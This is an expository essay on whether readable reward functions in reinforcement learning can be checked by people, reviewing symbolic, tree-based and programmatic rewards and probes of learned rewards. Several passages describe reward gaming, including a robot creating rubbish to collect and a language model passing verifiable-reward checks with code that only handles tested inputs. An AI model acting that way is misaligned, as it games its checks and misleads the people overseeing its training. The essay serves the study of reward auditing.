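# Can a Readable Reward Function Be Verified by Human Inspection?

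## Reading, explaining and verifying a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. A reward function gives a number to each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the numbers go up. The reward function stands in for what its designers wanted, so a mistake in it can become a mistake in what the agent does, and it is worth checking before training starts. One proposal for making that check possible is to produce reward functions that a person can read, as a formula, a decision tree or a short program. It is hard to say whether reading is enough for checking, partly because "checking" can mean several different tasks.

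### Rewards, returns and policies

At each time step, the agent's world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the world moves (often partly by chance) to a next state s′, and the reward function assigns the number R(s, a, s′). Some texts, such as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), define the reward on the state and action alone, a case the longer form also covers.

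A trajectory is one complete course of action, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and with γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes. Devidze's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explains that the algorithm makes a sequence of actions more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one, and that it has nothing to learn from if no reward arrives.

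Take a car that learns to drive under a reward of +0.01 per metre of progress and −c per collision, where c is a positive number that the designer picks. As a formula:

R = 0.01 · d − c · k

Here d is the number of metres the car advances along its route during the step, and k is the number of collisions in that step. A step in which the car advances two metres scores 0.02 without a collision and 0.02 − c with one.

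A designer can write that formula by hand in a minute, but it clearly lacks terms for red lights and for pedestrians who have to jump out of the way. The designer can keep adding terms, but for many tasks people cannot list everything they care about and weight each item correctly. That is the usual reason for learning a reward function from human demonstrations, comparisons or ratings instead, and both *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) start from it. With comparisons, for example, a person watches many pairs of recorded drives and picks the better one in each pair. A fitting procedure then looks for a reward function that gives the chosen drive the higher return as often as possible.

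A learned reward may still miss what people wanted. Michaud and colleagues conclude that learned rewards need auditing, and Jenner and Gleave want this done before deployment. But most recent learned rewards are deep neural networks, with too many weights for anyone to follow. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) say this opacity makes it hard to explain what agents do or to verify that their objectives are the intended ones. They instead fit decision trees to human preferences, and report results broadly competitive with neural networks.

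### Understand, verify, predict

Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka use a search algorithm to learn rewards as symbolic expressions. In a paper published online in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in December 2023, they claim that a human can parse such a reward to "understand, verify and predict" behaviour. Bewley and colleagues similarly see scope for "traceability, verification and explanation" in their trees, and Devidze calls structured, interpretable rewards easier to analyse and verify.

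The three verbs name three different achievements, and the driving reward is simple enough to pull them apart.

A reader understands the formula almost at once. Doubling the distance doubles the first term. Every collision carries the same penalty c, so the formula penalizes killing a cyclist no more than scraping a bollard. Nobody could have learned this by reading a neural network's weights.

To verify a reward function, the reader first needs a specific statement to test. The reader can confirm that "a collision never raises the score of a step" from the formula, because c is positive and has a minus sign in front of it. A glance at the formula is not enough to check that "a drive with a collision always scores below a drive without one", because that depends on sums over whole trajectories and on the size of c.

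Predicting behaviour requires still more information. What a car does after training depends on the roads it practised on, the sensor that counts collisions, the training algorithm and when training stopped. Devidze repeats a textbook example of a sensible-looking reward that can produce unintended behaviour: a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish may learn to make more rubbish so that it has more to collect. "One point per item collected" is easy to understand, but predicting that the robot will tip over the bin requires knowing what the robot can do, which the reward doesn't specify.

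The reader inspects a reward function, but the claim is about behaviour, which comes from a policy produced by training in an environment. Reward decomposition, a technique in Saulières's survey, illustrates this gap. It splits the reward into types that people can understand and compares two possible actions by type. For the car, it would compare metres gained and collisions risked. The quantities compared are expected returns, meaning how much of each type the agent can expect to collect if it takes an action now and then follows its policy. Computing them requires knowing the policy and the environment as well as R.

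### Readable to whom?

People in the field do not agree on what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found papers that called models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that the word covers several ideas. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept "ill-defined" and uses the same three headings. It places symbolic regression, the search for short formulas that fit data, under simulatability.

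The driving reward is simulatable by anyone who can multiply. It is decomposable if "progress" and "collision" mean what the reader thinks they mean, which the formula cannot guarantee. Lipton also warns about reading weights one at a time. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, and the model is readable either way.

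Lipton argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a model's format alone does not make it readable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is far more confident about interpretable models but also denies that one definition could serve every field. She says an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, so that it is useful to someone or follows known structure in the domain. With structured data that often means few terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they expect the reader's expertise and available time to matter.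 A claim that a reward is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader. For example, a control engineer would easily understand a term for squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes), but most passengers would not.

Researchers can at least test whether a reader understands a particular formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and must work out the model's output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and further questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval.

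*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier survey, proposes that "interpretability" should include enabling non-experts to predict a model's behaviour. By that standard, anyone who could interpret a reward function could automatically do what the third of Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka's verbs describes. But a reward function outputs only numbers, so a reader could meet the standard by predicting that a step scores 0.02, without being able to predict how the agent will steer.

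Legibility still has practical value. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects many do not know this. A transparent model would let them see the omission, just as readers of the driving reward notice missing terms. Rudin also recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and running the models again, so reading helped as one stage in a cycle that also included testing.

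### Accounts from outside the model

An explanation here is a separate object, such as a summary, a picture, a simpler model or a sentence in English, that people produce because they cannot follow the original. Rudin argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original everywhere would be the original, and nobody would need the opaque version. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user usually cannot tell which cases fall in that 10%.

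Matching a model's outputs is also limited evidence of how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a stand-in model can use race to reproduce the scores fairly well and still misdescribe how COMPAS computes them.

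Lipton describes a reinforcement learning study in which Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions that earn a high return and a second model to explain the strategy in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so training rewarded it for sounding like those players. Nothing in this setup ensures that its explanations match the reasons for the first model's actions.

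Michaud and colleagues applied saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect an output, to learned reward functions. They uncovered failures, but they also found that existing techniques often pick up irrelevant changes in reward. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods on text and tables by testing whether they helped people predict a model's output. Only two methods clearly helped, each only in particular conditions, and users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

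Current usage blurs these distinctions. Saulières's survey separates intrinsic methods, where the policy is readable by design, from post-hoc methods, which produce an account after training, but then, "by abuse of language", calls both "explanations". Readers therefore have to work out whether the word refers to the policy itself or to a description of it. Comparisons that might sort good accounts from bad are also scarce. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

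### Claims that a procedure could refute

Unlike the other two words, "verifiable" applies to a statement about a reward function. A claim is verifiable if there is a procedure that would expose it if it were false. For example, "The code computes 0.01 · d − c · k" is verifiable because running the code on steps with known answers would reveal an error such as measuring d in feet. Procedures range in strength from a small sample of tests to a proof, and "verified" means little unless both the claim and the procedure are named.

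The three properties come apart completely:

| | What it looks like alone |
|---|---|
| Interpretable | The driving formula, with the bare assurance that it "captures good driving". Anyone can read it and nobody has written a separate account of it. But nobody has laid down what would count against the assurance, so no procedure could refute it. |
| Explainable | COMPAS as outsiders see it. ProPublica's model offers an account of the score, the score itself is closed to inspection, and outsiders who hold only the account cannot settle whether the formula uses race. |
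| Verifiable | A neural network reward with ten million weights, and the claim that it ranks the human favourite higher in at least 90 of 100 held-back pairs of drives. Nobody can read the network or has tried to describe it, but anyone with access can run it and count. |

That last reward might be the one to trust if the 100 pairs resemble the drives that matter, but it might also fail badly on icy roads. The count supports only the claim about those pairs, just as the minus sign in the driving formula supports only a claim about the term it applies to.

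### Building it right and building the right thing

Engineers distinguish verification, checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, checking that the specification captures what people want. For the car, verification might find the mix-up between feet and metres. Validation would involve checking whether people want to share a road with a car that takes only distance and collisions into account.

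A system can do very well on the first and fail the second. Lipton retells the case of a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The model met its specification as a predictor of past deaths, but that specification was wrong for triage. This is the best kind of case for readable models, because a doctor who could read the rule could have objected to it using medical knowledge that nobody had written into the objective.

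Most of what people hope to get from inspecting a reward is validation in this sense, and there is less evidence than one would expect that readable notation helps with it. *STL* (2023), short for "surprisingly tricky logic", tested whether people could validate systems from specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the car never enters the junction while the light is red". Formal-methods researchers have often assumed that humans can interpret such specifications without further aid. The study concludes that this assumption is unreliable and that the experts among its participants were overconfident. Temporal logic differs from a reward formula, and a two-term reward is surely easier to understand. The result is still relevant to rewards because precise symbols with a fixed meaning did not by themselves let people judge whether the specified behaviour was the behaviour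 they wanted.

### Why nobody simply proves it

Formal verification would replace the human reader with a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification, given a model of its environment. In reinforcement learning, the policy is a natural thing to verify. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) searches for policies written as programs and reports that they can be verified symbolically, although its experiments covered only environments with symbolic inputs, not camera images. Saulières recommends statistical model checking, which samples runs of a system to establish, with a given level of confidence, whether a property holds. This method could estimate how often a policy uses an action that the user considers dangerous.

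The same tools are of little use for showing that a reward function is right. Someone could prove small things about the driving formula, such as how a collision affects the reward for a single step. Mathematicians have also proved general results that relate one reward to another. The best known concerns potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. This changes the reward but not the best policies. Devidze points out that such shaped rewards tend to be hard to read because they put numbers on every state and action, while hand-made rewards for subgoals are easy to read but don't guarantee that the best policies stay the same. A proof of this kind, however, starts from an original reward that somebody already accepts. Proving that the original is right would require a written statement of what people want, and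 the reward function was itself an attempt to write one. The proof would also need a model of the world, which for a car includes other drivers, weather and children playing near the road.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call this situation incompleteness, meaning that something is missing from the statement of the problem and so cannot be quantified. They distinguish it from uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about formally. Their examples of incompleteness include safety, where nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, and objectives that are only proxies for the real goal. Lipton makes a similar point about hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality together but can directly optimise only some of these. He traces the demand for interpretability to aims that are hard to encode as "simple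 real-valued functions". A reward function is itself a real-valued function, and Lipton adds that moving to reinforcement learning is unlikely to help, because it too relies on a well-defined scalar objective.

This is also the strongest argument for human inspection. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that where the formal statement is incomplete, an explanation can make the gaps visible to a person who knows the standard it leaves out. But the check is then only as good as that person's judgement of both the written reward and the consequences it doesn't describe.

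### What "verifiable rewards" verify

"Verifiable" has gained another meaning in the training of language models. In "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the model answers questions whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final number with a stored solution, and for a coding task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, without a learned reward model.

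The program verifies each answer against the stored solution or the tests. A model can still earn the full reward by reaching the right number through bad reasoning, or by writing code that returns the expected outputs only for the tested inputs. The program can refute the claim that an answer matches the key, but it cannot test whether matching the key is what we wanted from the model, which is a question of validation.

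## Reward functions built to be read

The driving formula is easy to read because a person wrote it and kept it short. A fitting procedure does not keep rewards short by default, so researchers who want a readable learned reward restrict the search in advance. They choose a notation, such as arithmetic expressions or decision trees, set a maximum size, and search only the rewards that fit. The notation determines what an inspector must read and how much a person must supply before learning starts. In some methods, the person supplies nearly everything except the numbers.

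### Formulas found by search

Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, evolve reward formulas for tasks where the agent gets a single score at the end of an attempt and so learns little about which steps helped. Their method keeps a population of small expressions. Each expression uses a fixed list of operations (addition, cosine, the smaller of two numbers, an if-then gate) to turn the agent's observations at one step into a number that serves as the reward. An agent trains on each expression. The method then ranks the agents by their final scores, keeps the best expressions, and makes new ones by swapping branches between two of them or replacing a branch at random. Each expression can have at most three layers of operations.

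Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka start from expert demonstrations instead. A recurrent neural network generates each formula one symbol at a time. They train the network with risk-seeking policy gradients, which use only the best-scoring fraction of its formulas. Ordinary training would improve the average formula, but the researchers need only one good one. They report performance similar to or better than neural-network methods.

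Sheikh and colleagues print one of their rewards, for PixelCopter, a game in which the agent flies between a floor, a ceiling and a series of blocks. The reward uses 22 operations and fits in about a dozen lines of code. Curiosity, the neural alternative in their experiments, computes its reward with three networks and 5,634 parameters. Sheikh and colleagues say they "cannot claim" that the symbolic reward is interpretable, only that it is easier to parse. They observe that it appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables. They also suggest that symbolic rewards are better suited to formal verification, though they don't verify one.

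Working through the printed code with the operator definitions in the paper's appendix gives a surprising result. Near the end, the code tests whether two intermediate quantities are equal. One of them is minus an absolute value, so it is never above zero. The other is either the square of the action variable or a number no smaller than 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can only be equal if both are zero, which requires the action variable to be zero. Carry that through to the last line and the whole program reduces to

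reward = the smaller of a/10 and 0

where a is the number that encodes the agent's action. The position, the velocity, the floor, the ceiling and the blocks all drop out. If the game encodes its actions as 0 and 1, this reward is zero at every step and an agent cannot learn anything from it. Perhaps the action codes include negative numbers, or the printed code differs from the code that ran. Agents trained only on symbolic rewards did reach the maximum score in PixelCopter, so other expressions from the same search presumably carried more information.

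A person can simplify the formula by hand in a few minutes, which nobody could do with 5,634 weights. But its discoverers had looked at the formula and mistakenly said that it depends on position.

The full method beat Curiosity on seven of eight control tasks and games and roughly tied on the other. However, it also maintained a population of agents that evolved without any symbolic reward, and these made up half the total on the four continuous-control tasks. On those tasks, agents that had only the symbolic rewards failed to learn effective behaviour. Curiosity was a weak baseline there, since it failed too even though it also received the environment's own step-by-step reward.

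### Trees fitted to comparisons

A reward tree applies yes-or-no tests to a step. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds the number assigned to steps that reach it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to grow such trees from comparisons between trajectories, and Bewley and colleagues refined it.

Suppose there are four recorded drives, A, B, C and D, each five steps long. The recordings give the speed and the gap to the car in front at every step. A person compares each of A and B with each of C and D, and prefers A or B every time.

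| Drive | Steps with a gap of at least 20 m | Steps at 15 m/s or more | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last column comes from the comparisons alone. The method models the probability that a person prefers drive j to drive i as 1/(1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ)), where g is a drive's estimated return, and fits the values of g to the choices. It then rescales them so that, in this case, the lowest is 0 and the standard deviation equals the average length of a drive, here 5. A and B won the same comparisons and C and D lost the same ones, so A and B each get 10 and C and D each get 0.

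Next the method spreads each drive's estimate evenly over its steps, so every step of A and B counts as 2 and every step of C and D as 0. A leaf's reward is the average value of the steps that land in it. Before the tree has any questions, all 20 steps share one leaf with a reward of 1. Every drive has a return of 5, and since ties count as errors, the tree gets all four comparisons wrong.

The method now tries possible questions. One is whether the gap is at least 20 metres. The answer is yes for 12 steps, nine of them from A and B, so that leaf gets 9 × 2 / 12 = 1.5. The other leaf holds eight steps, only one of them from a preferred drive, and gets 2 / 8 = 0.25. The four drives now have returns of 7.5, 6.25, 2.5 and 3.75, and all four comparisons are correct. A question about speed instead gives leaves of 1.2 and 0.8. Drive A then has a return of 5.6 while B, C and D tie on 4.8, so two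 comparisons are still wrong. The method therefore chooses the question about the gap. On larger problems it keeps splitting leaves until no single question reduces the errors or the tree reaches its size limit. It then prunes the tree by removing questions, weighing any extra errors against a penalty for each leaf.

The inspector sees the reward function "gap of at least 20 m: 1.5; otherwise: 0.25". The 0.25 is there because the person liked drive B, which included one step with a gap under 20 m, and the method credits every step of a drive equally. A reader could mistake it for a sign that people mildly approve of tailgating.

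Bewley and Lecue tested the original version, which chose its questions by a less direct criterion, on four small simulated tasks. They used about 600 comparisons per task, roughly an hour of human time, and several of the trees they show have 7 to 14 leaves. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained on each task's hand-written reward, so their results don't measure how much performance is lost by using a tree instead of a neural network.

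Bewley and colleagues did measure it, on three simulated aircraft-handling tasks called Follow, Chase and Land, with trees of about 20 leaves. Their main statistic is the performance an agent loses by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of what a randomly acting agent would lose. The median losses on the three tasks were 0.000, −0.030 and 0.014 for neural rewards and 0.120, 0.040 and 0.050 for trees (a negative loss means the agent did better with the learned reward). On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did but still produced worse agents. The comparisons came from a program that applied a known reward, not from people. On this evidence, Bewley and colleagues claim that trees "could enable more trustworthy and verifiable agent alignment".

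### Programs with gaps

An engineer often knows which events matter in a task but not how much each should be worth. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2022) lets the engineer write the reward as a program and leave the numbers blank. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in a small grid world. The program has five blanks, including the reward for reaching the goal, the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it.

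The engineer can also set constraints on the blanks. If the reward for picking up the key is larger than the penalty for dropping it, the agent can earn points forever by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. So Zhou and Li require the penalty to be at least as large as the reward, and they require that no other event earn a larger reward than reaching the goal.

The method then uses expert demonstrations to fill in the blanks. A sampler proposes values, and an agent trains on the program with the most likely values filled in. A neural network learns to tell the agent's trajectories from the expert's. The method adjusts the sampler towards values that make the network mistake the agent's trajectories for the expert's, since an agent that behaves like the expert is probably pursuing a similar reward. The search penalizes broken constraints but doesn't rule them out, so the final values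 are worth checking, which takes one addition and a few comparisons.

With ten demonstrations, the method produced capable agents on all three tasks, and on two of them a single demonstration was enough. Two established methods that learn from demonstrations with neural networks scored close to zero on the key-and-door task and failed on the next one. But the program already contained the engineer's list of relevant events, which the neural methods lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the readable notation rather than from those hints.

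Zhou and Li argue that specific constraints are hard to enforce on a neural reward but easy to state for a program. They warn that a program that meets its constraints may still be an ineffective reward.

### Rewards with a memory

Zhou and Li's programs can use the trajectory so far, which helps because many tasks depend on the order of events. A reward machine shows this history as a diagram. Each circle is a stage of the task, and each arrow shows which event moves the task to another stage and how much reward the agent gets. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) give the example of a robot that must visit the left inner office, then the right one, then return to its starting point, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10.

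In an ordinary reward machine the arrows carry labels such as E for "left inner office", and a separate program announces when each event has happened. A person who reads the diagram has to trust that program. Krug and Neider replace the labels with formulas about the robot's coordinates, such as "x ≥ 2 and x < 3", which puts the definition of the event on the page with everything else. (The name has an earlier use. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), the conditions can refer to the whole trajectory so far, and a person has to supply the machine's structure.)

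Their algorithm can also learn the machine. It starts by training an agent with a one-stage machine. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the environment's, the algorithm saves that trajectory as a counterexample. A logic solver then looks for a one-stage machine that reproduces every counterexample, and adds a stage each time it finds none. The result therefore has as few stages as possible for the number of formulas allowed.

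If some situations may not match any arrow in the solver's answer, the algorithm adds an arrow for them that stays in the same stage and gives zero reward. An inspector should treat that zero as a default, because the agent may never have been in those situations. The finished machine describes a reward that the environment was already giving. It can help someone discover what that reward encourages, but even a perfect match doesn't show that the reward was the right one.

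Krug and Neider report that their methods outperform baseline reinforcement learning and match existing reward-machine methods. They claim the reward machine gives the user an interpretable, step-by-step explanation of the task, but they don't present it as a substitute for a learned neural reward.

### Reward code from language models

Language models can write the whole program, including the numbers. Eureka, a system from 2023, had a language model write executable reward functions from a description of the task, trained agents on them, and returned the results to the model for another attempt. The inspector gets ordinary source code, which has no natural size limit like the cap on a tree's leaves, so its length depends on the model and the prompt.

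In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents that divide a long task into subtasks. Their system turns a written instruction into two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the current state and the previous subtask, so it can express an order such as "clear the table before washing up". The other scores each action within a subtask, so it can express a manner such as "carry glasses slowly". Qian and colleagues prove that such a pair can express more than a single function of state and action can.

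The system adds the output of the generated code to existing rewards for completing the task and its subtasks, and the agent optimises the sums. Someone who reads only the generated functions can see, for example, that carrying a glass too fast loses the agent two points, but not whether finishing early earns it five.

Qian and colleagues compare their paired rewards with single rewards, not with neural ones. They claim that agents trained with paired rewards follow human specifications more closely. They ran numerical experiments and experiments with human subjects, and their conclusions from both are about the agents' behaviour: how well they do the task and follow the instructions.

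### What an inspector gains

The best argument for all of these forms is that the agent trains on the same expression the reader sees, so the reader doesn't depend on a separate explanation. If a reward tree assigns 0.25 to a short gap, the training algorithm receives 0.25.

A tree also covers every possible step, including unrecorded ones, because each step reaches exactly one leaf. Reading the leaf values is therefore enough to find the highest possible reward and the conditions for getting it. Testing a neural network on a million examples wouldn't establish its highest reward, because an untested example might score higher.

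Readable forms also let people trace mistakes. Bewley and Lecue collected preferences from 62 people and used them to train a simulated car to drive to a goal. The car sometimes ignored the goal and drove straight ahead, and the reason was visible in the eight leaves of the reward tree. The car received 0.613 per step for being very close to the goal, but it also received 0.254 per step when it was far from the goal, near its starting line and facing away from the goal. One episode spent entirely in that second condition, for 200 steps, totaled about 51 points, compared with about 63 for an episode in which the car reached the goal and stayed there for 104 steps. The car always started out facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead, and the method had rewarded that behavior as well as reaching the goal.

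An engineer could delete the question about direction or change the 0.254 to a negative number. Correcting a neural reward usually means collecting more data and training it again, which may change other parts of the reward too. Bewley and Lecue instead advised rebalancing the recordings or gathering preferences while the agent trains. A careful reader might well have objected to the 0.254 beforehand, but Bewley and Lecue read the tree after they had seen the car misbehave, so the case shows only that reading can explain a known failure.

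Bewley and colleagues traced errors further back, to individual comparisons. In a tree with 17 leaves for the Chase task, they found that one leaf's implausibly high reward was based on a single step of a single trajectory. They also asked why flying below an altitude of 50 scored so badly. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory had entered the low-altitude leaf and the other had visited its neighbour instead, and the low-flying trajectory lost every time.

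Software can do some of the checking too. Krug and Neider's solver ensures that no two arrows apply at once, and a short script could check Zhou and Li's constraints or list all the leaves in a tree that assign a reward above a chosen threshold.

The reward function that people read sometimes differs from what the agent optimised. Qian and colleagues' generated code is one term in the sum that the agent optimised. Sheikh and colleagues pick the best agent from the whole population, which may be one that never trained on a formula. Reward trees can change after every batch of comparisons, so the final tree may differ from the one that shaped the agent's early habits.

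The bigger gap in the evidence is that hardly anyone has tested whether outsiders can find mistakes in these rewards. Bewley and Lecue asked their 62 participants to compare recordings, rank the tasks by difficulty and guess whether the method would work, but did not ask them to check a tree for mistakes. Bewley and colleagues used a program in place of human judges and left human preferences to future work. Neither Sheikh and colleagues nor Zhou and Li tested any readers. In the successful inspections so far, researchers read their own rewards, sometimes with the true reward available for comparison. Bewley and colleagues, for example, could compare their 17-leaf tree with the true reward, but no true reward is available when the preferences come from people.

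### What happens as expressions grow

A smaller reward function is easier to read, but how small it can be depends on the notation. Each question in a reward tree concerns one feature, so the leaves divide the feature space into boxes. If the true reward rises steadily with distance, a tree can only approximate it in steps, and smaller steps require more leaves. This may be why the trees fell furthest behind neural networks on Follow, where the true reward was a linear function simple enough to read in one line. Bewley and colleagues suggest that this gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but say that this needs further experiments.

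Logical formulas can grow faster than they appear to. When Krug and Neider's algorithm learns its own thresholds, it prevents two arrows from applying at once by writing each condition as "inside this box and outside all the others". A box needs two inequalities per coordinate, so with two coordinates and three boxes, each arrow's condition has 12 inequalities. With the eight variables of PixelCopter and the same three boxes, it would have 48. Zhou and Li, who argue for programs, say that large reward machines are cumbersome to design and can be difficult to understand.

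Length is also an imperfect measure of readability. In a sum such as the driving formula, a reader can take one term at a time, because adding a term doesn't change the others. A reader can't do this with nested expressions. In the PixelCopter reward, one equality test near the end cancels nearly everything above it, so a reader who understood every earlier line but missed this test would be wrong about the whole. Concept-based reward models, which combine scores for named qualities, keep the final rule short by moving the complexity into whatever computes those scores.

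Keeping the expression small can make a reward function better or worse. Bewley and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more likely to rely on features that merely accompany good behaviour, and pruning can reduce that risk. But a small tree can also leave out distinctions that matter. In the Chase task, the true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other aircraft. The 17-leaf tree split on distance, but its lowest threshold was 43.3, so it treated a distance of 20 and a near-collision alike unless some other feature separated them. The threshold is easy to read, but a reader would notice the problem only if they already knew that 20 was the right distance or thought to ask what happens at zero.

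## What the terms of a learned reward respond to

In the driving formula, k is the number of collisions in a step. On a real car, some device has to supply that number, perhaps a sensor that registers sharp jolts. Such a sensor would count hitting a pothole as a collision and miss a slow push against a pedestrian's leg. A reader's conclusions from the formula about k would still hold, but k would be the number of jolts instead of the number of collisions.

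Engineers who write a reward by hand choose the sensor, but in a learned reward, training determines what a term responds to. This can be anything that reliably accompanied the right answer in the data. In an example Michaud and colleagues adapt from earlier research, a dashboard indicator lights up whenever a human driver brakes, so a reward fitted to recordings may come to favour braking when the indicator is on. That reward would fit the recordings well, even though no driver brakes because of the light.

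### Probing a reward network

Michaud and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They probed the networks themselves, whereas Russell and Santos had earlier examined decision trees fitted to a reward function.

Gradient saliency computes how fast the reward would change with each input at a single step of the agent. For the driving formula, these rates are the same at every step: 0.01 per metre, −c per collision, and zero for anything else the car records. For a network that receives images, there is one rate per pixel. Those rates differ from step to step and describe only the effect of small changes to the current image.

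An occlusion map is made by blurring one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes. This suits larger images, where an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much. Both methods suggest features the reward might depend on. To test these, the researchers drew counterfactual inputs by hand, showing situations that may never occur in the environment.

The networks had an easy task because they learned from true rewards rather than noisy human judgments. Each one learned to reproduce the rewards attached to steps recorded from an expert agent. In the first environment, an agent moves around an 11×11 greyscale picture and earns 1 for covering a goal block, which sits in the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward depends on both the picture before the step, which shows where the goal is, and the picture after it, which shows whether the agent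 is on the goal. But the learned reward's gradients were far larger for the picture after the step.

Once the agent covers the goal, no goal block is visible. The researchers therefore guessed that the network had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 otherwise. They tested this guess on steps that the environment never produces.

| Hand-made step | True reward | Learned reward |
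|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent has just reached one of two goal blocks | 1 | close to 0 |
| Agent has reached a goal, with many more in view | 1 | negative |

On ordinary steps, the network's output closely matched the true reward. If someone had used this network in a formula as a term called "goal reached", the recordings would have been consistent with that name.

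### Wrong outputs, good behaviour

Michaud and colleagues then built an environment with goals in both corners, where reaching either one still earns a true reward of 1. The learned reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so its outputs were badly wrong. Yet agents trained on it earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and training depends more on such differences than on the absolute values.

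The same learned reward would fail in an environment where touching a certain object removes every goal block. It would reward the agent for touching that object, and the agent would earn a true return of zero. The probes reveal the same shortcut in this environment as in the one where it is harmless.

A similar gap appeared in two Atari games, where the true reward is 1 whenever the player scores. Occlusion maps showed that the learned reward in Breakout responded mainly to the position of the ball, which makes sense. In Seaquest, it responded mainly to the score display. Seaquest updates the display in the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward from a change in those pixels without recognising the digits. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward, so the network can't predict the reward this way.

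When the researchers erased the display, the Breakout outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest outputs became much noisier, just as the maps had suggested. They also trained agents on each learned reward:

| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score erased | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
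| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score erased | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

By the ratios in the last column, the Seaquest reward did slightly better than the Breakout reward with the display and much better without it. Someone who had only the occlusion maps would have trusted the Breakout reward and rejected the Seaquest one. The ratios are single figures with no measure of spread, so the ranking may be due to chance, but they don't support using the maps to predict behaviour.

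Michaud and colleagues explain that existing methods treat every change in a reward function's output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive constant changes the outputs enormously without affecting the best behaviour, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can redirect the agent. They also warn that their own methods could give a false sense of security, because a reward function can be flawed even when those methods reveal no problems.

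### Rewards built from named concepts

Unlike pixels, the terms in some newer rewards for language models have names, such as "honesty" or "helpfulness". These names can mislead readers, who already have firm ideas of what the words mean.

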